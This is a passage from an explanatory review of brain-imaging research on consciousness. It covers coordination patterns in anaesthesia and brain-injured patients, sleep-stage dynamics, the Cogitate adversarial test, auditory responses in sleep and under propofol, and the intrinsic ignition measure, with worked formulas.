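Later studies using other methods found broadly the same result, but differed in some details. *Graph models of brain state in deep anesthesia reveal sink state dynamics* (2025) describes human brains under deep propofol as tending towards a few low-complexity "sink" states and switching between states less. *Transient brain activity dynamics discriminate levels of consciousness during anesthesia* (2024) reports that the brain networks of anaesthetised macaques kept their layout but stayed active for longer. Which networks were active together depended on the drug, so different anaesthetics have similar but not identical effects.

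### Four patterns in patients with brain injuries

Demertzi and colleagues applied the same idea to 159 people in Liège, Paris, New York and London, Ontario. The main analysis compared 47 healthy people with 42 minimally conscious patients and 36 vegetative patients, all scanned at rest without sedation.

They compared the signals' phases (how far each signal was through its cycle at a given moment) instead of using sliding windows.

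1. Average the signal within each of 42 regions, chosen from six large networks, and keep only the slow fluctuations, whose cycles last from about 11 seconds to two minutes.
2. Find the phase of each region's signal in every image. If x is the signal and h its companion from the Hilbert transform, the phase is the angle whose tangent is h/x.
3. Subtract the phases for every pair of regions. There are 42 × 41 / 2 = 861 pairs, so each image becomes a list of 861 phase differences. A difference of zero means that two regions peak together, and a difference of half a cycle means that one peaks when the other is at its lowest.
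4. Sort the images from all 125 people into four groups with a clustering program. The program starts with four random patterns, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each pattern to the centre of its images, and repeats this until the groups settle. The researchers ran it 500 times, because an unlucky start can produce poor groups.
5. For each person, calculate the share of images that belong to each pattern (its rate), how long the brain stays in a pattern, and how often it moves from one pattern to another.

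The four coordination patterns that emerged differed mainly in how widely and how strongly regions were linked:

- a **complex pattern**, with positive and negative coordination between distant regions
- a **visual pattern**, in which the coordination mainly involved the back of the head
- a **uniformly high pattern**, in which most regions rose and fell together
- a **low-coordination pattern**, in which most links were weak.

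The complex pattern resembled the wiring least, and the low-coordination pattern resembled it most.

#### Rates and transitions

The complex pattern was least common in vegetative patients, more common in minimally conscious patients and most common in healthy people. The rank correlation between group and rate (rho) was 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. The low-coordination pattern showed the opposite trend (rho −0.6). The other two patterns were about equally common in all three groups. Despite the strong trends in the first two, the complex pattern occasionally appeared in vegetative patients and the low-coordination pattern in healthy people, so a single image cannot show whether someone is conscious.

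Healthy people and minimally conscious patients also stayed in the complex pattern for longer than vegetative patients did, and moved more often from it to the visual and uniformly high patterns. Vegetative patients tended to stay in the low-coordination pattern. A common pattern will have longer runs by chance, so the researchers shuffled each person's sequence of patterns, measured the average run again, and subtracted the result from the real average.

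#### The entropy of pattern use

Demertzi and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly each person's brain used the four patterns. If p is the rate of a pattern, the entropy is:

H = −Σ p log₂(p)

If a brain spends a quarter of its time in each of the four patterns, each pattern contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, for a total of 2 bits, the maximum for four patterns. If the rates are instead 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first pattern contributes about 0.36 bits and the other three about 0.33 each, for a total of about 1.36 bits. The total is 0 bits if the brain stays in one pattern the whole time.

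Entropy was lower in vegetative patients than in the other two groups, so their brains divided their time less evenly among the patterns. Entropy does not depend on which pattern dominates, so it can supplement the rates but not replace them. A brain that spent 70% of its time in the complex pattern would have the same entropy, 1.36 bits, as one that spent 70% in the low-coordination pattern.

It also ignores order. A brain that went through the four patterns in a fixed cycle, one image each, would score the full 2 bits although its next pattern was always certain. The researchers therefore calculated the entropy rate too, which measures how uncertain the next pattern is when we know the current one:

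entropy rate = −Σ pᵢ Pᵢⱼ log₂(Pᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the rate of pattern i, Pᵢⱼ is the probability that pattern j follows it, and the sum runs over every pair of patterns. The fixed cycle has an entropy rate of 0, because each Pᵢⱼ is either 0 or 1. The entropy rate was lowest in vegetative patients, higher in minimally conscious patients and highest in healthy people, so the sequence of patterns was least predictable in the healthy group.

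#### Slopes against the wiring

Demertzi and colleagues measured how closely each person's activity followed the wiring by plotting how often each pattern occurred against its resemblance to the wiring and fitting a straight line. A steep slope means the person spent most of the scan in patterns that resemble the wiring. The median slope was 1.5 in vegetative patients, 0.94 in minimally conscious patients and 0.34 in healthy people.

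This agrees with the monkey studies, but it adds little independent evidence. Each line has only four points, and the two middle patterns differ little between groups, so the slope depends mostly on the rates of the complex and low-coordination patterns.

The wiring map is also an approximation. It comes from scans of five healthy men, so it doesn't include the damage to the patients' own connections. It also has no negative connection strengths, so a pattern with many negative correlations is likely to match it poorly. The finding that a pattern departs from the wiring may therefore partly be the same as the finding that it contains negative correlations.

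### Covert awareness and propofol

Comparing healthy people with vegetative patients confounds consciousness with responsiveness. Demertzi and colleagues tried to separate the two by studying 11 more patients, none of whom showed any deliberate behaviour at the bedside. Changes in brain activity showed that five could nevertheless follow instructions to imagine something. The other six could not. The researchers assigned each new image to the nearest of the four patterns from the main analysis.

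The five patients who followed instructions had the complex pattern more often and the low-coordination pattern less often than the other six. Their slopes were similar to those of healthy people. Because the two groups of patients behaved alike at the bedside, the difference between them is the study's best evidence that the patterns track something beyond behaviour.

*A systematic investigation of the association between network dynamics* (2020) objects that the two groups still differ in more than consciousness. To imagine playing tennis on request, a patient must understand the instruction, remember it and keep up a demanding mental task, so the complex pattern might be a sign of preserved thinking. A patient with severe damage to language or memory could fail the task and still feel pain or see light. To answer the objection, researchers would need to study people who are conscious but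 capable of very little thinking.

The objection also applies to the six patients who failed the task. Their failure does not show that they had no experience, so the low-coordination pattern may not mean that experience is absent.

Demertzi and colleagues also examined 23 patients under propofol, of whom six were vegetative, 14 were minimally conscious, and three had recovered beyond that state. In all three groups, the low-coordination pattern was the most common and the complex pattern was rare, with no clear difference between diagnoses. This fits the view that propofol removed whatever awareness the patients had, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a difference.

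The doses were also low, because doctors gave these patients only enough propofol to keep them still in the scanner. The patients stopped moving, but they may still have been having experiences. They were also different people from those in the main analysis, so the study does not show the patterns changing within a person as the drug takes effect. *Dynamic Patterns of Global Brain Communication Differentiate Conscious From Unconscious Patients* (Golkowski, Willnecker and colleagues, 2021) provides some support on this point. It describes brain-wide patterns of fMRI activity that reliably disappear when people lose consciousness under general anaesthesia.

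### Sleep inside the scanner

Demertzi and colleagues did not study sleep, but other experiments have scanned people as they slept while recording their EEG. According to Demertzi and colleagues, one such experiment, by Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2013), found that negative correlations between regions disappear in sleep, as they do in monkeys under propofol. The same experiment showed that activity in two large networks loses its long-range dependence on its own past in deep sleep, which resembles the fall in the Hurst exponent in the monkeys.

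Stevner, Vidaurre and colleagues (2019) give a fuller account of the stages in *Discovery of key whole-brain transitions and dynamics during human wakefulness*. They scanned 57 healthy people for 52 minutes each as they lay with their eyes closed and drifted towards sleep. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to the activity of 90 brain regions. Such a model assumes that the brain is always in one of a fixed number of states, each with its own typical activity and correlations between regions. It estimates from the data what the states are, when each is active, and how likely each is to follow another.

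The researchers set the number of states at 19 and gave the model no information about sleep stages. Even so, the states matched the stages that an expert had scored from the EEG. In the 18 people who reached N3:

- three states were typical of wakefulness
- no state was typical of N1, which used a mixture of states that also occurred in other stages
- two states dominated N2
- one state dominated N3.

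States typical of N2 and N3 lasted longer than the others. The brain switched between states less often in N2 and N3 than in wakefulness and N1, and least often in N3. Stevner and colleagues also report that it visited fewer different states per minute in N2 and N3. This is harder to interpret, because dividing by time lowers the scores of longer stages. If a brain visits 10 different states in 10 minutes, it scores 1 per minute, but if it takes 20 minutes to visit the same 10 states, it scores 0.5. The switching rate is a better measure because the brain can keep switching for as long as the stage lasts.

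Sleepers often report experiences from N1, which fits its grouping with wakefulness. The results for N2 and N3 fit the reports less well, because the brain switches much less in both stages than in wakefulness, yet sleepers report an experience in about half of awakenings. The brain may switch more in N2 or N3 sleepers who are having experiences than in those who are not. Stevner and colleagues did not wake people to ask, so their averages combine both groups.

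REM sleep would be a better test, because if switching follows experience, it should recover in REM. None of these 52-minute scans included REM. *Reproducible, data-driven characterization of sleep based on brain dynamics and transitions* (2024) includes it. Twelve people slept in a scanner for two nights, and a hidden Markov model found 21 states. A model trained on one night's data accurately predicted the other's, so the states are stable features of these sleepers. The model also divided REM and N2 into smaller parts, so neither is uniform. To connect the parts with experience, researchers would have to ask sleepers what they experienced in each.

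### From humans to roundworms

If diverse anaesthetics affect monkeys and people similarly, they might also have similar effects on much more distant relatives. In a 2026 *Nature Neuroscience* study, Andrea Luppi of the University of Oxford and colleagues compared humans, macaques, marmosets, mice, zebrafish and roundworms awake and under anaesthesia. Cockerill (2026) reports in *Your Brain Under Anesthesia Behaves Surprisingly Like a Worm's, Scientists Discover* that these species represent 700 million years of evolution.

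The researchers used fMRI for the mammals. The fish and worms were genetically modified so that their neurons lit up when they fired, which let the researchers observe neural activity more directly. The drugs also differed between species. This variety strengthens the study, because a side effect of one drug, or a quirk of blood flow in the scanner, is unlikely to appear in all six species.

In all six species, however, activity in different parts of the nervous system became less coordinated and harder to predict from earlier activity. Cockerill quotes a commentary by the anaesthesiologists George Mashour and Zirui Huang, who call the probability of finding this in all six by chance "vanishingly small". They interpret the result as a final common pathway of anaesthesia, in which local circuits keep working but can no longer sustain activity, pass it on or combine it with activity elsewhere.

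The loss of predictability is compatible with the EEG studies, in which signals became more repetitive under propofol, because the measures cover different lengths of time. An EEG dominated by slow waves is repetitive over seconds, while the fMRI signal may become more erratic over tens of seconds. *Three anesthesia drugs all have the same effect in the brain*, an MIT news article by Trafton, also describes neural activity as increasingly unstable under three anaesthetics.

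#### What worms can tell us about experience

A roundworm has a few hundred neurons, and no one knows whether it experiences anything, but it does stop responding to its surroundings when anaesthetised. In the passages that Cockerill quotes, Luppi and colleagues are careful to describe what the anaesthetised animals share as a "breakdown of responsiveness to the environment", and do not mention a loss of experience.

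The six-species result is therefore better evidence about responsiveness than about consciousness. A worm can respond to a touch only if a signal travels from its sensory neurons to the neurons that control its muscles. If its circuits stop passing activity on, the worm will stop responding, whether or not it ever felt the touch. Hudson (2020), in *Anesthesia as Decoupling?*, makes a related argument about the drugs. Anaesthetics also slow the movements of plants and stop amoebae from responding to their environment. Hudson suggests that the drugs may have a general effect on all neurons, and that the loss of consciousness may be a "happy accident".

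The study's design makes this limit hard to avoid. Keeping only the effects common to all six species removed anything specific to one drug or scanner. If worms have no experience, it also removed anything that matters only for experience.

We could instead conclude that worms are conscious and that anaesthesia ends their experience. The result is consistent with this but gives us little reason to believe it, because the worm's behaviour has a simpler explanation.

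Coordination could still matter to human experience despite the shared pattern. Losing it could stop a worm from moving and also stop a person from having experiences, even if worms have no experiences. Coordination would then be necessary for human consciousness but not sufficient for consciousness in general. To find out whether it is necessary, researchers have to study people who are unresponsive but having experiences.

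### Slow signals and moving heads

Demertzi and colleagues kept only fluctuations with cycles of 11 seconds or longer, but an experience can change several times a second. The patterns therefore cannot correspond to individual thoughts or perceptions. The researchers accept this and say they aimed to identify global states of consciousness, not its contents. They add that the fMRI signal correlates with very slow electrical changes in the cortex, which may help integrate information over large distances. This makes it reasonable to compare states using fMRI, but the patterns may be a slow by-product of the faster coordination that matters for experience. The patterns also do not show how far a single spontaneous burst of activity spreads, which other researchers measure as intrinsic ignition.

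Head motion changes the signal in many regions at once, which can look like coordination. The number of images spoiled by motion did not differ significantly between healthy people, minimally conscious patients and vegetative patients (P = 0.3). The researchers also removed the estimated effects of movement from the signals, so motion is unlikely to explain the differences between these groups. The comparison with patients on propofol is less secure, because doctors had sedated those patients to stop them moving.

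Data cleaning can create negative correlations. Some groups subtract the average signal of the whole brain to remove the effects of breathing and heartbeat. Some regions must then fall below the new average whenever others rise above it. Barttfeld and colleagues reply that they processed all the scans in the same way, so the cleaning cannot fully explain a difference between wakefulness and anaesthesia.

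The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the same subtraction can have a larger effect in one state than in another. Hahn, Zamora-López and colleagues report in *Signature of consciousness in brain-wide synchronization patterns* that the level of brain-wide signals differs between wakefulness, the stages of sleep and anaesthesia. A better answer comes from the human study, in which Demertzi and colleagues estimated noise from the brain's white matter and fluid, without subtracting the whole-brain average, and still found negative correlations in the complex pattern.

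### How many patterns there are

The monkey studies sorted brain activity into seven groups, Demertzi and colleagues used four, and the sleep studies used 19 and 21. These numbers do not show how many states a brain has, because a clustering program returns as many groups as its user requests, even if brain activity varies smoothly and has no natural groups.

Demertzi and colleagues repeated the clustering with three to seven groups, and the patterns most and least like the brain's wiring stayed much the same each time. Barttfeld and colleagues also found that their main results did not depend on the number of groups. We can therefore be fairly confident about these two patterns, and less confident about the ones in between. Entropy does depend on the number of groups, since seven equally common patterns give about 2.81 bits and four give 2, so we cannot compare entropies between studies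 that used different numbers.

The results can also depend on which recordings are sorted together. When Uhrig et al. sorted only the waking and sevoflurane scans, the state closest to the wiring took up 31% of the time in wakefulness and 53% under moderate sevoflurane. When they sorted the scans from all the drugs together, the figures were 32% and 31%, as in the table above. The difference in time spent in this state nearly disappeared, although the average rank still differed between the two conditions.

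### Low coordination in people who are awake

The low-coordination pattern also appeared in healthy people who were supposed to be awake. If this pattern were a reliable sign of unconsciousness, these people would have lost consciousness repeatedly while resting in the scanner.

Some participants may have dozed off. People often fall asleep during long scans with nothing to do, and *Brain states govern the spatio-temporal dynamics of resting-state functional connectivity* (2020) cites evidence that drifting between sleep stages can explain much of the change in fMRI correlations over time. If this happened here, the low-coordination pattern would be a sign of sleepiness, and it would not be surprising in healthy people.

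Demertzi and colleagues had no EEG to check for microsleeps, lapses into sleep that last a few seconds, so they looked for indirect signs in the scans:

- Head movements showed no substantial link with any of the patterns.
- The low-coordination pattern did not come with the changes in blood oxygen that are typical of microsleeps.
- It did not become more common as the scan went on, as one would expect if people were getting sleepier.

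All three checks provide evidence against microsleeps. But each relies on the same slow signal as the patterns, so it could miss a lapse of a few seconds. An EEG recorded during the scan would be a more direct test.

The researchers also suggest mind blanking as an explanation, in which a person is awake but has no particular thought or perception to report. The volunteers had no task, so their minds had plenty of opportunity to go blank. If a mind blank is a brief absence of experience, the low-coordination pattern may mark unconsciousness even in someone who is awake.

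However, a person who reports a blank, like a sleeper who wakes with nothing to report, may have forgotten an experience or found it too faint to describe. Demertzi and colleagues did not ask the volunteers what was in their minds, and they call the explanation speculative. Researchers could test it by interrupting people at random during a scan and asking what they were experiencing just before. If the low-coordination pattern came before reports of a blank more often than before reports of a thought, that would link the pattern to the content of experience in people who were awake and able to respond throughout.

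## How far local activity spreads through the brain: ignition

Coordination patterns show which regions are active together, but not how far activity spreads from where it starts. Neuroscientists who study this spread use "ignition" to mean two different things. In evoked ignition, a sound or picture first activates a small part of the cortex, and a fraction of a second later the activity suddenly spreads to much of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, this sudden spread makes the information conscious. Intrinsic ignition is the brain-wide integration that follows a spontaneous burst of activity in one region. Researchers measure it with fMRI over several seconds.

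### Stimuli that people notice and stimuli they miss

To study evoked ignition, experimenters present a stimulus so faint or brief that people notice it on some trials and miss it on others. Because the stimulus is always the same, any difference in the response must come from the brain. *Top-down mechanisms of anesthetic-induced unconsciousness* (2014), a review, concludes from such experiments that activity in the primary sensory cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the senses, is not enough for conscious perception. When people perceive the stimulus, activity is widespread in frontal, parietal and temporal areas. According to *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, the workspace theory also predicts that this wider activity comes late, after an unconscious response in the sensory areas.

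The theory attributes this suddenness to feedback. Sensory areas send signals forward to higher areas, which send signals back that strengthen the original activity. If that activity is strong enough, the loop amplifies itself, while inhibitory neurons suppress competing activity so that only one content ignites at a time. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* describes simulations in which very brief or weak stimuli fail to start the loop, and the activity they evoke dies out. The spread should therefore be all or none, so that near the threshold, a slightly stronger stimulus should produce a far wider response.

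However, some of the late activity may come from remembering or reporting the stimulus, as the P300 wave probably does.

### A test agreed in advance by rival theorists

The Cogitate Consortium looked for ignition in people who could see every stimulus clearly. Supporters of the workspace theory and of integrated information theory (IIT) first agreed with neutral researchers on what each theory predicted (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*). The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data.

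The results appeared in *Nature* in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Of the 256 participants, 120 had fMRI, 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG) and 34 were patients with electrodes inside the skull. MEG records the magnetic fields produced by the brain's electrical currents. All participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and looked out for a few chosen targets. The main analysis of timing used pictures irrelevant to the task, to reduce the effects of deciding and responding.

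The workspace theory predicted ignition in the prefrontal cortex 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appeared, and again after it disappeared, because the workspace then needs updating to the blank screen the person sees. IIT predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay active and synchronised with one another for as long as the picture was in view.

The prefrontal cortex responded at 123 of 655 electrodes when pictures appeared. A program could use prefrontal activity to tell whether someone was seeing a face or an object with about 70% accuracy (guessing would give 50%), but only for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. No prefrontal electrode showed the predicted pair of responses, one when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared. A more flexible search found one electrode with both responses, but they came after 0.15 seconds, earlier than the theory predicted. The method could detect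 such pairs, because it found them at ten electrodes in the visual cortex. Prefrontal activity contained no detectable information about which face or object the person was seeing.

IIT's prediction about duration held, since 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as the picture was visible. But the sustained synchronisation that the theory also predicted did not appear.

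#### What each side can say

Supporters of both theories wrote their own interpretations, and Ferrante and colleagues let readers decide. *The Consciousness of Neuroscience* (2023), a commentary on the first results, concluded that the workspace theory had done worse. Both theories can survive because the experiment tested their predictions about where and when activity occurs, not their core mathematical or computational ideas. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist could keep those ideas and change the predicted brain areas.

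The synchronisation that IIT predicted could have been missed because only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Defenders of the workspace theory could reply that people had no reason to attend to a picture's disappearance, so the blank screen may never have entered the workspace. But this would imply that people were not conscious of a blank screen directly in front of them. The results from when a picture appeared are more favourable to the workspace theory, because an additional analysis found brief links between prefrontal and visual areas in the time window it predicted.

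*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the more important lesson is about measurement. Some other theories also expect the prefrontal cortex to supply the content of visual experience, so the same recordings count against several theories.

Participants missed none of the stimuli, so the experiment could not test whether ignition distinguishes stimuli people see from those they miss. Everyone was awake, so the results concern how the brain represents the content of experience and cannot show whether ignition fails in sleep or anaesthesia. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the next planned test, which would compare the two theories in monkeys and mice.

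### Sounds played to sleepers

Sleepers keep their eyes closed, so researchers test them with sounds. For *Disruption of hierarchical predictive coding during sleep* (2015), Strauss, Sitt and colleagues recruited 31 people, limited them to four hours in bed the night before, and recorded MEG and EEG before, during and after a morning nap. They played sequences of five short vowels that could be unexpected in two ways.

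- **A local surprise** is a change within a sequence, as when the fifth vowel differs from the first four (*a a a a u*).
- **A global surprise** is a rare sequence. In some blocks, 80% of the sequences ended with a different vowel, so five identical vowels were the surprise, although nothing changed within the sequence.

To detect a global surprise, the brain must keep track of whole sequences over many seconds. In awake people, a global surprise causes a sustained response that begins near the auditory cortex, spreads forward and lasts until at least 0.7 seconds after the fifth vowel. This response includes the P300, and Strauss and colleagues consider it a sign of conscious processing. The volunteers pressed a button whenever they noticed a global surprise, including as they fell asleep.

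| State | Delay of the first response to a vowel | Peak about 150 ms after a local surprise | Sustained response to a global surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 73 ms | Present | Present |
| N1, still pressing the button | 82 ms (all of N1) | Too weak to detect | Present |
| N1, no longer pressing | 82 ms (all of N1) | Too weak to detect | Absent |
| N2 | 100 ms | Absent | Absent |
| REM | 94 ms | Absent | Absent |

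During sleep, the first response to a vowel was delayed but as strong as in wakefulness, so the sounds still reached the cortex. The sleeping brain also distinguished a changed vowel from a repeated one, though without the usual peak at 150 milliseconds. The sustained response to global surprises disappeared as soon as people stopped pressing the button. In N2 sleep, a rare sequence still caused a brief early response if the person had heard the same vowels before falling asleep, but no lasting activity followed.

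The sustained response also occurred in awake people who only listened attentively, so pressing the button does not explain it. The N2 results come from 19 people and the REM results from only nine. No one was recorded in N3, the stage that most other studies compare with wakefulness.

A second experiment, with 11 other people, examined the missing peak. Two vowels alternated, so the surprise was a repetition (*a u a u u*). Neurons usually respond less to a sound they have just responded to, so a stronger response to the repetition must come from a failed prediction. The repetition produced a peak at about 150 milliseconds in wakefulness but no detectable response in N2. Strauss and colleagues conclude that sleep spares simple adaptation to repeated sounds and disrupts prediction.

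If they are right, sleep changes processing well before ignition should occur, and the late response may be missing because of an earlier failure. Other studies disagree about the prediction signals. The review *Automatic Sensory Predictions* (2021) reports a consensus that these signals can occur in REM sleep and a continuing debate about NREM sleep.

#### Recordings from inside the sleeping brain

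Electrodes inside the skull show more precisely where the response weakens. Hayat, Marmelshtein and colleagues (2022), in *Reduced neural feedback signaling despite robust neuron and gamma auditory responses*, played clicks, words and music to 13 patients with epilepsy while they were awake and asleep. Of 713 neurons or small groups of neurons, 55 responded to the sounds. On average, their responses were 28% smaller in NREM sleep than in wakefulness. They shrank by 15% in the primary auditory cortex, which could be due to chance, and by 40% elsewhere. Responses that began longer after the sound during wakefulness also weakened more in sleep.

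*Diminished Auditory Responses during NREM Sleep* (2016) describes a similar gradient for speech, with greater losses in areas that handle more complex aspects of language. In both studies, the response faded gradually from one area to the next, unlike an all-or-none loss. However, a gradual weakening in sensory areas could still leave too little activity to start ignition in later areas.

Hayat and colleagues found a larger change in slower rhythms. In wakefulness, a sound reduces the power of waves between 10 and 30 cycles a second. In NREM sleep, this reduction was 82% smaller at the larger electrode contacts and 43% smaller at the fine wires. The researchers think the reduction reflects feedback from higher areas to lower ones, so sleep may mainly disrupt that feedback. This would fit the workspace theory, in which ignition depends on feedback, but the link between these rhythms and feedback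 is an inference. The patients listened passively, and even when they were awake, most responses were in the temporal lobe. The study therefore provides little information about whether a brain-wide response disappears in sleep.

#### Dreamers who do not hear the sound

A person can be conscious without showing the sustained response to global surprises. The response is absent in REM sleep, yet people report an experience in about four out of five awakenings from it. Hayat and colleagues also found that the reduction in slower rhythms was about two thirds smaller in REM than in wakefulness. Likewise, people in N1 who have stopped pressing the button are often having an experience.

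The late response to a sound is therefore a better guide to whether someone is aware of the sound than to whether they are conscious at all. A dreamer is conscious but disconnected from the environment, so there is no reason to expect a sound that never enters the dream to ignite a workspace occupied by the dream. Strauss and colleagues describe sleep as unconsciousness of the environment. Their results support that description but do not show that experience is absent in N2 or REM sleep.

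### Sounds under propofol

*Anesthesia-induced loss of consciousness disrupts auditory responses beyond primary cortex* (Krom, Marmelshtein and colleagues, 2020) studied how responses to sound spread in patients with epilepsy who were about to have their electrodes removed. In nine sessions, anaesthetists slowly increased the dose of propofol while the patients heard bursts of 40 clicks a second. In most sessions, the patients also heard words and pressed a button when they heard a target. The researchers compared wakefulness with the first few minutes after a patient stopped responding. At each of 612 electrode contacts, they measured how consistently the signal followed the clicks, from 0 (at random) to 1 (identically every time).

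In wakefulness, signals at 66% of the contacts followed the clicks, and these contacts were spread across every lobe of the cortex. Under propofol, only 22% did, and 95% of these were in the temporal lobe, which contains the auditory cortex. The median consistency across all contacts fell from 0.40 to 0.17, but in the primary auditory cortex it was still high, at 0.73.

Individual neurons showed the same contrast. Krom and colleagues recorded 20 neurons in the primary auditory cortex, which gave 59 responses to words. Under propofol, 70% of these responses did not change significantly, 20% grew stronger and 10% grew weaker. In a neighbouring auditory area, 71% of responses grew weaker and none grew stronger. The contrast was less clear in two other auditory areas, where responses were weak in wakefulness and slightly stronger under propofol. A Cognitive Neuroscience Society conference abstract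 reports a similar result in 13 patients, whose widespread response to rhythmic sounds shrank to a small area under propofol.

These results agree with the experiments in which a magnetic pulse set off only a local response. Sound is a more natural stimulus than a pulse, and it still reached the cortex, so the failure is largely in how activity spreads from there. But Krom and colleagues counted people as unconscious when they stopped responding in the task completely. They argue that the EEG, the dose and the lack of deliberate reactions to pain indicate true unconsciousness. These signs make wakeful awareness unlikely, but a dreaming person could show all of them.

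The loss of the response to global surprises is an even less reliable sign of unconsciousness under propofol. According to *Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep* (Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues, 2025), propofol suppresses this response at doses too low to make people unconscious. People given these doses may be too drowsy to keep track of the sequences, although they can still hear them. Nourski and colleagues consider it a more promising sign when areas outside the auditory cortex stop responding to local surprises.

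#### How intact the early response is

Individual neurons can change their responses greatly even when the average response looks normal. Gosselin, Bagur and Bathellier (2024), in *Massive perturbation of sound representations by anesthesia in the auditory brainstem*, followed the same neurons in mice from wakefulness into anaesthesia with isoflurane or a combination of ketamine and medetomidine. They recorded from the first relay of the auditory system, well before the cortex. Many neurons changed how strongly they responded to a sound, or switched between increasing and decreasing their activity. A program trained on the waking responses could not identify sounds from the responses under anaesthesia. Yet the population still carried almost as much information about the sounds as it did during wakefulness.

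Krom and colleagues followed individual neurons and found that most responses in the primary auditory cortex were stable, so the mouse result may not apply to light propofol anaesthesia in people. That result is still a reason not to assume that anaesthetics affect only later stages of processing.

Wider responses can persist under anaesthesia. *Brain-wide fMRI responses to auditory and visual stimuli in awake mice* (2026) also covers mice anaesthetised with ketamine and xylazine. In these mice, sounds caused clear responses outside the auditory areas only in the cerebellum, but visual stimuli still activated several higher areas. Most of these responses were more restricted than in awake mice. So unless the anaesthetised mice were having experiences, a response in a higher area is not enough to show that an animal is conscious.

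### Bursts that begin inside the brain

The activity behind a dream starts within the brain, so an experimenter cannot use sounds to control when it begins. *Novel Intrinsic Ignition Method Measuring Local-Global Integration Characterizes Wakefulness and Deep Sleep* (Deco, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2017) instead uses spontaneous bursts of activity as the starting point. Its method works on an ordinary fMRI scan.

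1. Average the signal within each of 90 brain regions, and keep only fluctuations with cycles of about 14 to 25 seconds.
2. Record an event whenever a region's signal rises through a fixed level. A later study of meditation sets this level at one standard deviation above the region's average.
3. For each image, find the phase of every region's signal, and calculate how closely each pair of regions is in step.
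4. Choose a threshold between 0 and 1, link every pair whose score reaches it, and count the regions in the largest connected group.
5. Repeat this for every threshold from 0 to 1, and average the sizes. This gives the brain's integration at that moment.
6. Average the integration over four images after each event, which takes about eight seconds, and then over all of the region's events. The result is the region's intrinsic ignition.

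The score for a pair of regions in step 3 is:

P = e^(−3d)

Here d is the phase difference in radians (a full cycle is about 6.28). The score is 1 if the regions are exactly in step, 0.22 if they differ by half a radian, and 0.05 if they differ by one radian.

#### An example with four regions

Suppose regions A, B, C and D have phases of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 radians. The pair A and B scores 0.74, B and C 0.55, A and C 0.41, and C and D 0.12. D's scores with A and B are even lower. As the threshold rises, the largest group breaks up.

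| Threshold | Largest connected group | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.12 | A, B, C and D | 4 |
| 0.12 to 0.55 | A, B and C | 3 |
| 0.55 to 0.74 | A and B | 2 |
| 0.74 to 1 | Any single region | 1 |

To average the sizes, we multiply each by the width of its range and add the results:

4 × 0.12 + 3 × 0.43 + 2 × 0.19 + 1 × 0.26 = 2.41

The integration would be 4 if all four regions were exactly in step, and close to 1 if they were far out of step. If the event was in A and the next three images had values of 2.9, 2.7 and 2.0, the event's score would be the average over the four images, 2.50. If A had one other event, with a score of 3.10, A's intrinsic ignition would be the average of the two scores, 2.80.

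A weakness of the measure is that the largest group does not have to include the region where the event happened. If the event in the example had been in D, the first image would still score 2.41, even though D is out of step with the other regions and belongs to the largest group only at the lowest thresholds. The measure therefore shows how integrated the brain is after an event in D, not that activity spread from D.

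#### Wakefulness and deep sleep

Deco and colleagues applied the method to scans of 18 people who passed through N1, N2 and N3, with the stages identified from EEG recorded during the scan. Intrinsic ignition was lower in N3 than in wakefulness in all 90 regions, and the difference in the average was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The variation in ignition across regions also differed between the two states (p < 0.005).

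The researchers repeated the calculation after shuffling the phases among the regions' signals, and the scores were lower still (p < 0.0001), so the regions were more in step than chance would produce. This does not show that the events contributed to the coordination, because shuffling the phases destroys all coordination, whether or not it follows an event. A more specific test would keep the phases and move the events to random times. If the scores stayed the same, the measure would only reflect how coordinated the brain is in general. Deco and colleagues provide some evidence that the events have a real effect, since they chose the eight-second window to match the time integration took to return to its usual level.

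The result fits Stevner and colleagues' finding that the brain switches between states less often in N3, but the two findings may not be independent. Both studies used 52-minute scans in which 18 people reached N3, so they probably analysed the same recordings.

In both studies, no one woke the sleepers to ask about their experiences, and neither analysis included REM sleep. The lower ignition in N3 could therefore equally reflect a loss of arousal or responsiveness.

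Intrinsic and evoked ignition also differ in timescale. A sound or picture should ignite the workspace in about a third of a second, whereas intrinsic ignition is an average of the slow fMRI signal over eight seconds, during which many separate ignitions could occur. Deco and colleagues think the same long-range connections produce both kinds. That is plausible, but to confirm it, researchers would have to measure both in the same people and check whether they rise and fall together.

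#### A model with weaker connections

To investigate why intrinsic ignition falls in N3, Deco and colleagues simulated the 90 regions on a computer. Each simulated region is on the border between random noise and a steady rhythm. Scans of 16 other people supplied the strengths of the connections. If x is a region's signal and C the strength of the connection between two regions, the other regions pull on region j as follows:

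pull on region j = G × Σ Cᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)

The sum runs over all the other regions, and G, the global coupling, scales all the connections by the same factor. If G is 0.3, C is 0.2, and two regions are at 0.5 and 0.1, the first pulls the second upwards by 0.3 × 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.024.

The researchers tried many values of G and chose the one at which the model best matched how closely real brain regions stayed in step. This best-fitting value was 0.3 for wakefulness and smaller for N3. In the wakefulness model, ignition varied most between regions at the best-fitting value, which Deco and colleagues take as a sign of a strong hierarchy, in which some regions are much better than others at integrating the brain. In the N3 model, ignition varied most at a value other than the best-fitting one.

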